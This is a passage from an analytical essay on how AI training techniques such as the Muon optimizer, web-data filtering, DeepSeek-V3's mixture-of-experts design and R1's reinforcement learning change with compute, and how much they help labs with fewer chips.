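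Muon, an optimizer that competes with AdamW, offers a mid-sized gain and spread in the opposite direction, from hobbyists to large labs. AdamW, a version of Adam, treats every parameter separately. It keeps a running average of each parameter's corrections and divides that average by their typical size, so that parameters with small, steady corrections still move.

Muon treats a layer's parameters as a single matrix, so the averaged correction is also a matrix. In practice, a few directions dominate the correction and many others are very weak. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong. Doing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating a step made only of matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. In the simplest version of that step, a direction with strength s gets the new strength 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a strength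 of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a faster version of the same idea. The usual explanation for why Muon trains faster than AdamW is that weak directions carry information that AdamW takes longer to learn.

Keller Jordan, an independent researcher at the time, and several collaborators developed Muon in 2024 through a public contest to train a small GPT-2-sized model to a fixed error as fast as possible on a machine with eight chips. Muon cut the record time by about a quarter. Contests like this produce many tricks, not all of them useful elsewhere. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one that gives each chip only the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents per step, so that no single long document dominates an update to the model. Skipping the rest of a long document works in the contest because so short a run uses a tiny part of the available text,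 but a frontier lab that is running out of good text needs those tokens.

Muon did carry over to larger training runs. In February 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. In its comparisons, Muon needed about 52 percent as much compute as AdamW to reach the same error. Moonshot then used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens, using roughly 10^23 FLOP. Two changes made this possible. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, because without it the parameters kept growing over a long run. It also rescaled each matrix's correction according to the matrix's shape, so that one learning rate suited them all.

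Moonshot used Muon again for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. At that size, attention scores sometimes grew out of control, so Moonshot shrank the parameters responsible whenever a score passed a cap. Zhipu AI also used Muon for GLM-4.5, released the same month. Neither release compares Muon with AdamW at full scale, so the evidence for the twofold saving comes from smaller comparisons. That estimate also depends on how well Moonshot tuned AdamW, and badly tuned baselines have misled researchers about optimizers before.

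If the saving holds at every scale, Muon belongs in the constant row of the example with 10 units against 1. A lab running at contest scale could do without the fixes, but a lab training a trillion-parameter model might lose weeks to unstable runs before it worked them out. Moonshot therefore published one part of the recipe that was useful to anyone and another that was useful only to a developer with many chips.

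### Filtering the web

Of these techniques, data filtering is the most likely to give a smaller gain as compute grows. Developers take most of their training text from the web, where much of the text is advertising, menus and garble, and filter out what looks bad. A strict filter removes nearly everything. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open dataset, keeps about 1 percent of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens.

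A lab with little compute can't train on even all of the good text once, so it loses nothing by filtering strictly. A lab with a lot of compute runs out of good text and has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this pattern in models trained on captioned pictures. In the smallest runs, keeping only the top 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best, and keeping 40 percent worked worst. As compute increased up to twentyfold, the advantage of the strictest filter faded quickly.

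Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether enough compute makes filtering pointless for language models. Training on all of Common Crawl was out of reach, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50 percent of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2.1 percent. They then trained models of many sizes on each version for increasing numbers of steps, with many passes over the same text, and measured the error on three collections of cleaner text.

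With a model of 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training. When the researchers added web pages with the words in random order, the 15-million-parameter model got worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when they were eight times the size of the original sample, and that run was still improving when it ended. Scrambled pages still show which words occur together, which a large model can use.

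This supports a limited form of Patel and Han's conjecture that useless text displaces something useful in a small model but not in a large one. Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why. Suppose that text comes in several non-overlapping kinds, each taking up one unit of a model's capacity. A model with at least as many units as there are kinds can learn them all, so the useless text displaces nothing. With fewer units, it has to leave some kinds out, and its error rises by the squared strength of each one it drops.

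The compute needed to reach that point depends on how much text there is. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered sample overtook RefinedWeb, a standard filter, after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. The researchers estimate from such results that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would beat RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

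That projection assumes 24,000 times as much text as the largest sample they tested, so the real crossing could be far from 10^30. It also covers only RefinedWeb, a looser filter than DCLM-Baseline, and leading labs presumably have better filters than either. The experiments left out mixture of experts, synthetic text and all training after pretraining. The researchers expect synthetic text to push the crossing point higher if it acts as more good data, and they expect filtering to still matter wherever compute is the bottleneck.

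On these numbers, the equalizing effect of filtering is small for now. A leader at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a rival at a tenth of that are both far below the crossing point, so both gain from filtering, the rival somewhat more. The rival would close much of the gap only if the leader got close to 10^30 FLOP while the rival stayed behind.

Better data may still be the most valuable technique on this list. Epoch AI suspects it is behind much recent progress, and it was the largest guessed factor in nanochat's savings. No one outside the leading labs has measured how the gain from their private data changes with scale. If that gain changes as it does with public filters, a stolen data recipe would help a small developer more than it helps its owner, and the thief could copy it without the engineering that very large runs need. The thief would have to adjust the recipe, though, because a filter that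 suits the leader's compute budget is too loose for a tenth of that budget. Tightening it would take some experiments.

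## DeepSeek-V3: a strong model trained with fewer chips

Filters and optimizers each reduce the compute needed for one part of training, but people who think that a shortage of compute makes a lab more efficient usually point to a whole model, such as DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with American export rules. Meta had used about 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.84 million on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and which Sanderson and colleagues judge to be no better.

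No rival had to steal this saving. DeepSeek published most of the recipe, though not the training data.

### Using a small part of a large model

Between its attention layers, a Transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These layers hold most of the parameters and account for most of the computation. A mixture of experts replaces each of them with many networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. The model can then hold far more parameters without doing more computation per token.

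In DeepSeek-V3, nearly every feed-forward layer has 256 experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the top eight. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the computation needed for training at about 250 billion FLOP per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and needs 2,448 billion.

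Routers tend to favor a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designers added a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the scores that decide where tokens go. After each training step, it slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts are chosen, and the original scores still determine how much weight the model gives each chosen expert's output.

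### Less memory and smaller numbers

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, mainly saves memory when the model answers users. Unlike multi-query attention, it gives each head its own keys and values, but it stores them all in compressed form. For each token, the model multiplies its internal list of numbers by a matrix to get a much shorter list, and stores only that. When a later token needs the keys and values, two more matrices rebuild them from the short list. Training adjusts all three matrices together with the rest of the model, so the model learns which information it can discard.

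DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token this way, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 7 gigabytes instead of 52. Part of the difference is that Llama has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61, but DeepSeek-V3 also stores about 3.6 times less per layer. The saving lets a lab with few chips serve more users on the same hardware and keep more of it for training. It also helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates huge numbers of attempts.

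Low-precision training keeps the number of calculations the same but uses fewer bits for each one. Most developers stored a model's numbers in 16 bits during training, while DeepSeek used 8 for most of the heavy calculation. This halves the memory they take up and in theory doubles the chip's speed on those steps. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so software has to scale each group of numbers to fit the largest one, and a single extreme value squeezes the rest towards zero. DeepSeek limited the damage by scaling small groups separately, 128 numbers at a time for the signals that pass through the network.

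The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, because it rounds the running total. In a test on sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the total to more precise registers after every 128 terms and kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the router, at higher precision. To test the method, it trained two models, about the size of its earlier ones, on about a trillion tokens. Their error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of the 16-bit versions.

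A FLOP count misses this saving altogether, as it missed the benefit of FlashAttention.

### Working around a restricted chip

The H800 is as fast as the H100 for the calculations that matter in training, but its links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Slower links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts, which has to send tokens to experts on other chips and send the results back. In DeepSeek-V3, communication took about as long as calculation, so a chip that did only one at a time would have spent about half its time not calculating.

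DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that sends two streams of work through the model in opposite directions, so that a chip can calculate for one stream while it communicates for the other. It also wrote low-level code to handle communication between chips, and avoided a common way of splitting layers across chips that depends on fast links.

DeepSeek changed the model itself to suit the chips. It divided the 256 experts among eight servers and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. Each token therefore crosses the slow network between servers at most four times, and moves between chips within a server over faster internal links. The router can't always choose the eight best experts under this rule, but DeepSeek accepted this small restriction to reduce network traffic.

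The value of this part of the recipe depends more on the type of chip than on the number, so a comparison of large and small runs doesn't capture it well. A lab with H800s would gain a lot from copying it. A lab with H100s has less of a communication bottleneck to work around, but it would still gain from running communication and calculation at the same time.

### Where the elevenfold saving comes from

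Almost all of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours comes from the mixture of experts, which reduces the calculation needed for each token. Llama needed 9.8 times as much calculation per token, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text, roughly 15 trillion tokens each. These figures also imply that DeepSeek got only slightly more calculation out of an hour on an H800 than Meta got out of an hour on an H100, even though 8-bit numbers could have made the chip up to twice as fast. The low-precision format and the communication work seem to have made up for the slow links and the extra traffic, but added little speed beyond that.

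The factor of 11 is still a poor estimate of what the recipe is worth. Meta's engineers wrote that they chose a standard dense Transformer, which uses every parameter on every token, to keep training stable. DeepSeek therefore beat a deliberately conservative design, and a lab that already used a mixture of experts would gain much less by copying DeepSeek's recipe. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also reflects different chips and other improvements, and that their method can't account for differences in training data. For mixture of experts alone, they prefer a figure of about 7, from an older test of two models that used the same FLOP per token.

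The two models also have different strengths. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat other open models and roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was weaker on factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on software engineering. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its R1 reasoning series, and American companies have alleged that it used outputs of their models too. To the extent that V3 learned from other models, part of its quality came from compute not counted in the 2.788 million GPU hours.

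### What $5.6 million pays for

Many people remember V3 for its training cost, which DeepSeek estimated at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000.

DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Some of those trials were large. The bigger of the two precision tests trained a model like DeepSeek-V2 on a trillion tokens. At 155 billion FLOP per token, that took about 4 percent as much calculation as pretraining V3, so two dozen such tests would have matched the pretraining run.

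The figure also leaves out most of the cost of the hardware. It includes the chips only as part of a rental price for the hours of the run, which took less than two months. DeepSeek also needed chips for research and for users during the rest of the year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited a report, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. That would be about 24 times as many as it used for V3.

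So $5.6 million greatly understates the cost of inventing the recipe, but it is a fair estimate of the cost of copying it, because the figure leaves out the research, which a copier can skip. The copier would still need comparable data and engineers who could make the run work on the first attempt. DeepSeek says it never had to restart the run from an earlier point, probably because it had tested each part beforehand.

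### How much mixture of experts is worth

Most of the compute savings come from the mixture of experts, so the recipe's value to a smaller lab depends on how that gain changes with scale. Published estimates of the gain range from a factor of 2 to more than 40.

Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest figure, at most 2, which they took from earlier studies. One of those studies, on image models, found slightly less than 2. Another, which compared models at equal FLOP, suggested substantially less, and a third found more but did not hold FLOP equal. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that the gain is the same at every scale. They acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may give a gain that grows with scale, but leave those out because their accounting stops in 2023.

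Forethought objects that this puts the largest of the supposedly scale-invariant gains in the wrong group, and cites two studies that found larger gains that rise with compute. In the earlier one, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran more than 100 experiments with experts of different sizes. Designers had usually made each expert as large as the layer it replaced. The researchers made the experts smaller and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which kept the computation per token about the same and let the router match tokens to experts more precisely. They estimate that such a model trained with 10^20 FLOP performs as well as a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain exceeds 40 times beyond 10^25 FLOP.

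They also explain why a 2022 study had predicted that dense models would outperform mixtures of experts at very large sizes. The study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so a mixture of experts needs more text than a dense model and does badly when training is short.

The factor of 40 is the least reliable of these numbers. The models in the experiments had at most 3.7 billion parameters, so the claim about 10^25 FLOP extrapolates far beyond them. The fitted formula also has an error floor of 0.47, while most other researchers put the floor for web text between about 1.7 and 2.0. This suggests the formula is less accurate far above the tested range.

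Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, under another name. They kept the calculation per token fixed and varied the share of experts used at a time from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent. The smallest share gave the lowest error at every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. With the share fixed, the gain grew with compute. From these runs they predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time.

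They then tested the prediction by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion, of which 0.85 billion were active, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts ended with slightly lower error with about a seventh of the computation. A direct comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve, though this one covered a single pair of models and came from a company that was about to build a product line on the design.

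Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers choose to hold fixed. Krajewski and colleagues recommend smaller experts as compute grows, but Tian and colleagues found that experts can be too small and that the best size hardly changes with compute. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier formulas, each of which omits at least one quantity included in the paper's own formula.

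For a rival with less compute, how steeply the gain rises with compute matters more than the size of the gain, and the estimates differ much less on steepness than on size. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the gain doubles over a 100,000-fold rise in compute, or grows about 15 percent for each tenfold rise. In the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted, it grows about 25 percent for each tenfold rise. The table shows how this affects the lead of a developer with ten times the rival's chips once both use the technique.

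| Estimate | Basis | Gain | Rise for each tenfold increase in compute | 10:1 gap once both use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Earlier studies | At most 2 | None assumed | 10:1 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Over 100 runs | 20 at 10^20 FLOP | About 15 percent | About 11.5:1 |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 300 runs and one large test | 7 at 10^22 FLOP | About 25 percent | About 12.5:1 |

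The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose about 145 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. By comparison, the gain from mixture of experts is nearly constant across scales, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would keep at least four-fifths of it. The change with scale is also small enough to agree with the theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), in which adding experts often changes the constants in a scaling law but not the exponents.

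The low and middle estimates may both be about right for different sizes of run. At 10^18 FLOP, the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted gives a gain of a little under 3, close to the 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used. Extended to V3, which took nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives 11 or 12, about the same as the ratio to Llama. This match is only suggestive, because Tian and colleagues' main experiments were about 10,000 times smaller than V3. If Gundlach and colleagues had used 7 instead of 2, and the gains simply multiplied together, their total for 2023 would be near 12,000 instead of 3,360, and much closer to the 22,000 they were trying to explain. But few developers were using designs like V3's in 2023, so 2 is a defensible choice.

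All three estimates count FLOP and ignore memory and communication. Ant Group's mixture of experts has nearly three times as many parameters to store as the dense model it matched. In a timed test, Krajewski and colleagues found that the smallest experts lost their advantage because routing took too long. A lab with few chips or slow links will therefore save less time than you would expect from the FLOP estimates, unless it also does engineering like DeepSeek's.

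A small lab is unlikely to run short of training text. Tian and colleagues' formulas imply that, with 10^22 FLOP, the best mixture-of-experts model would train on about 320 billion tokens and the best dense model on about 180 billion. The web has vastly more text than either would need.

### Whether scarcity produced the recipe

Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, say they limited each token to four servers, avoided splitting layers across chips and added network cards because the H800's internal links were slow. They tested ideas on small models first because full-scale tests would have cost too much, then put everything into a single large run. This is good evidence that a shortage pushed them towards particular solutions.

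A shortage of compute doesn't explain the largest saving, which came from the mixture-of-experts design. Google researchers had already built mixture-of-experts Transformers by 2020, when Google had more compute than almost anyone. The design relies heavily on links between chips, which were the H800's weak point. DeepSeek chose it to save calculation, and that choice created the need for much of the engineering that looks like a response to export rules. DeepSeek developed latent attention itself, but it belongs to a line of memory-saving methods that began with multi-query attention, also from Google.

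*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a more general reason to expect scarcity to matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that past techniques favored large runs, perhaps because developers were building larger and larger runs when they found them. If so, a field short of chips would look for different techniques and might find some that suit small runs. This is plausible, but V3 is weak support for it, because on most estimates its main technique helps large runs slightly more than small ones.

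V3 also doesn't prove that a chip shortage usually helps. Many labs had fewer chips than the leaders in 2024, but very few produced a model this good. DeepSeek may have had unusually good engineers who would have done even better with more chips.

### Two readings of the same model

In early 2025, commentators drew opposite conclusions from V3. Sanderson and colleagues argue that it shows export controls can't completely prevent targeted countries from building models near the frontier. Zhao and colleagues make a related claim, that fitting the model to the hardware helps smaller teams compete on more equal terms.

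Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it was compared with were trained, and he judged it to be worse than them by about a factor of 2 in cost, so a model that cost 8 times less would have been on trend. He also said that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the billions in some press accounts. On those numbers, V3 was at best an ordinary step on a cost curve that every leading lab was following.

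He also argued that because a smarter model is so valuable, a lab that learns to train more cheaply spends at least as much as before and gets a better model. American labs would apply DeepSeek's methods to runs costing billions. If those methods are worth about as much to them as to DeepSeek, the gap between their models stays as wide as the gap in chips.

DeepSeek also used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. V2 has 236 billion parameters and needs 155 billion FLOP per token. V3 has nearly three times as many parameters and needs 60 percent more computation per token.

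Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and supports strict export controls, and outsiders can't check his fourfold rate or the cost of Claude. But his main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of about threefold a year, the expected saving would be a factor of 6 instead of 8, which is still most of what V3 achieved.

But V3's being on trend also supports the other side of the argument. The trend describes labs with plenty of chips, and DeepSeek kept up using 2,048 restricted chips, at least for the final run. If the worry is that a rival will reach a dangerous capability, it matters little that its progress was ordinary.

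V3 is also a weak test of what export controls can do. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The first version of the rules had slowed the links between chips. Software could partly make up for that, but making up for a shortage of chips is much harder. Zhao and colleagues report that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000.

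### Who used the recipe

DeepSeek published its methods and released code for several of them, including DualPipe and the communication software. The clearest adopters are other Chinese labs. Moonshot AI wrote that Kimi K2's design is similar to DeepSeek-V3's, including its latent attention. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer instead of 256, and half as many attention heads. Zhipu AI used DeepSeek's way of balancing experts in GLM-4.5 but kept an older form of memory-saving attention. Tian and colleagues used a measure of expert size that suited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and their test model used 3.4 percent of its experts at a time, almost the same share as DeepSeek-V3 (9 of 257).

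These labs had chips and budgets closer to DeepSeek's than to those of the leading American labs. The recipe was very useful to them, and they didn't have to repeat the research behind it.

There is less evidence about compute-rich labs. Meta moved to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, and most layers of both Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 use it, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can generate text. Meta may have learned from DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence of copying. Mixture of experts was public long before V3, and Google had announced in February 2024, ten months before V3, that Gemini 1.5 used it. Llama 4 also did not adopt DeepSeek's own attention design, and its attention stores much more per token.

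OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their best models, so if they used DeepSeek's methods, outsiders probably wouldn't know. Labs that release their models, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, can't hide it. Counting known adopters may therefore overstate how useful the recipe was to compute-poor labs. If Amodei was right that leading labs regularly find gains of this size, those labs may already have had most of the recipe.

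DeepSeek itself has said that a lack of compute holds it back, despite its efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues quote its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with fewer total FLOP. The company planned to fix this by using more compute for pretraining.

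## Reasoning models: copying o1 within months

In September 2024, three months before DeepSeek published most of V3's recipe, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that reinforcement learning had produced this behavior, but it kept its specific method secret and hid the model's full working from users. Rivals therefore knew that the idea worked but not how to carry it out.

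Several rivals had reasoning models within months of o1's release. Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of one, QwQ-32B, before the end of 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, about four months after o1 first appeared, and published both the model and the method.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's paper on the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starts with an experiment called R1-Zero. The researchers took V3 straight after pretraining, when it had learned only to continue text, and showed it no examples of good reasoning. They gave it problems whose answers a program can check, including about 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 15,000 logic puzzles, and programming problems with tests. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning before its answer.

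The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for following the format, and nobody graded the reasoning. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the correct attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. Each step used 32 questions, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps. PPO, the standard method at the time, also trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO does without it, which saves memory and compute. In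 DeepSeek's test on a small model, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in quality.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches when it got stuck.

But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable solutions, mostly cleaned-up output from R1-Zero, then ran reinforcement learning again with a reward for keeping to one language. Next it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them correct reasoning samples from the previous stage. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

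R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and o1 scored 79.2. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 75.7, and on short factual questions R1 scored 30.1 percent and o1 47.0. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI counts o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 tests with scores for both, and expects o1 to be slightly better overall because labs choose which scores to publish. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of R1, appeared in *Nature* that September.

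### What the copy cost

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. This tenfold difference mostly reflects the compute used to train the two base models, though people often cite it as a measure of how little compute DeepSeek needed to copy the idea. V3's pretraining accounts for nearly all of R1's total, and the guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute after pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1's reinforcement learning took.

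DeepSeek's own cost is clearer. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and producing the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours is about 5 percent of what V3 took, and comes to $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. Before DeepSeek published the hours, Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million by assuming much larger batches of attempts. Like V3's $5.6 million, the $294,000 leaves out earlier experiments. DeepSeek ran those for R1 on a model with 30 billion parameters.

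Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training, despite the small outlay, improved models about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would. If the gain is the same at every scale, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can use the method to match the best model the leader had before adopting it. R1 roughly fits this. In DeepSeek's comparison, it beat GPT-4o, the presumed base of o1, on all but two tests.

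The gain is too uneven to describe with a single multiplier. Between V3 and R1, the AIME score doubled from 39.2 to 79.8 percent, but the score on a test of real software repairs rose only from 42.0 to 49.2, and on short factual questions from 24.9 to 30.1. The method improves the skills it is used to train, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

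The gain also requires more compute at serving time, because the model writes thousands of extra tokens for a hard question. The mathematics examples in R1's fine-tuning data average about 6,000 tokens. A lab with few chips needs the extra compute for every answer, though V3's efficient design reduced the amount for DeepSeek. R1 sold for $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 for $60, but Epoch AI attributes the difference mostly to OpenAI's profit margin.

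### Why a weak model learns little

The formula for the advantage supports Forethought's suspicion that this technique needs scale. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero, so a weak model uses most of its compute on attempts it learns nothing from. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time will have at least one success in 81 percent of its groups of 16. That share falls to 15 percent for a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time, and to under 2 percent for one that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time.

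A lab can avoid some of this by giving a weak model easier questions, but then the model learns to solve easier questions. For this reason, Epoch AI argues that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a strong, cheap base model.

DeepSeek's own attempts support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning brought no real gains on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but a 30-billion-parameter model did well enough to justify scaling up. DeepSeek later ran large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and it reached 47.0 percent on AIME. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, reports that a copy of the same model trained on R1's outputs reached 72.6 percent. The 32-billion model does almost as much calculation per token as V3, so compute per token can't explain why R1-Zero did so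 much better.

Others then did better with small models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, collects scores on two years of AIME:

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 71.0 | not given |
| DeepSeek's run on Qwen | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 47.0 | not given |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi's own base, 7 billion | 56.4 | 46.3 |
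| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 43.3 | not given |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 7-billion model trained on R1's outputs | 69.8 | 52.3 |

The survey uses an earlier score for R1-Zero than the 77.9 percent in DeepSeek's revised paper. Xiaomi's model has less than a quarter of the parameters of the one in DeepSeek's 32-billion run and scored 9 points higher, so 47.0 percent was not the limit for a model of that size. Part of Xiaomi's advantage may come from its own pretraining. Skywork's model got closest to R1-Zero, but it started at 55.5 percent because it had already learned from R1's outputs, so its result depends on the compute DeepSeek used for V3 and R1.

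*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that small teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved reliably across the tests. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on three mathematics tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Two other models improved on AIME 2024 but not clearly on AIME 2025, a sign that they had been fitted to the older test.

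The small replications reproduced the basic effect, showing that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to solve many contest problems from rewards alone. But the scores are for mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and they don't show that such a model acquires R1's range. The evidence suggests that the gain grows with the quality of the base model, rather than appearing only above a threshold that small labs can't reach.

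Forethought gives two reasons why nobody has measured that growth properly. Reinforcement learning matters mainly because it makes models better at tasks they didn't train on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Reinforcement learning is also the last stage of a long process, so a difference between two models might come from their data or pretraining instead.

### How the returns change with compute

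Two studies at least measure how one model improves as it gets more reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They tested each version on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, fitted badly, so they used a curve that flattens out:

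R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

They ran their best recipe for 100,000 chip-hours, and the curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters at a time, and it reached a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model.

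Their most useful finding for a thief is that training recipes differ in the best performance they can reach. Many popular adjustments, such as the order in which the model sees the problems, change only how fast it approaches that ceiling. Others change the ceiling itself, such as computing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This helped because the chips that generate answers and the chips that train on them otherwise calculate slightly different probabilities for each token.

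This breaks the compute-equivalent gain as a measure. A technique that only halves M has a gain of 2 at every scale. But no amount of compute takes a recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 to a score of 0.55, so the gain from the precision fix has no upper limit for scores above 0.52. A small lab still on the rising part of the curve would benefit less. The researchers also found that some methods look better with little compute but end up worse with a lot, so a lab that can run only small tests may choose the wrong recipe unless it fits the curve to its results.

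Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what a model gains from reinforcement learning in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. Over 16 attempts per question, the average number of different approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model got more problems right on the first try, but on many tests, especially in mathematics, it solved fewer than the original when both had 1,024 tries. Training mostly made the model use its better approaches more often and abandon others.

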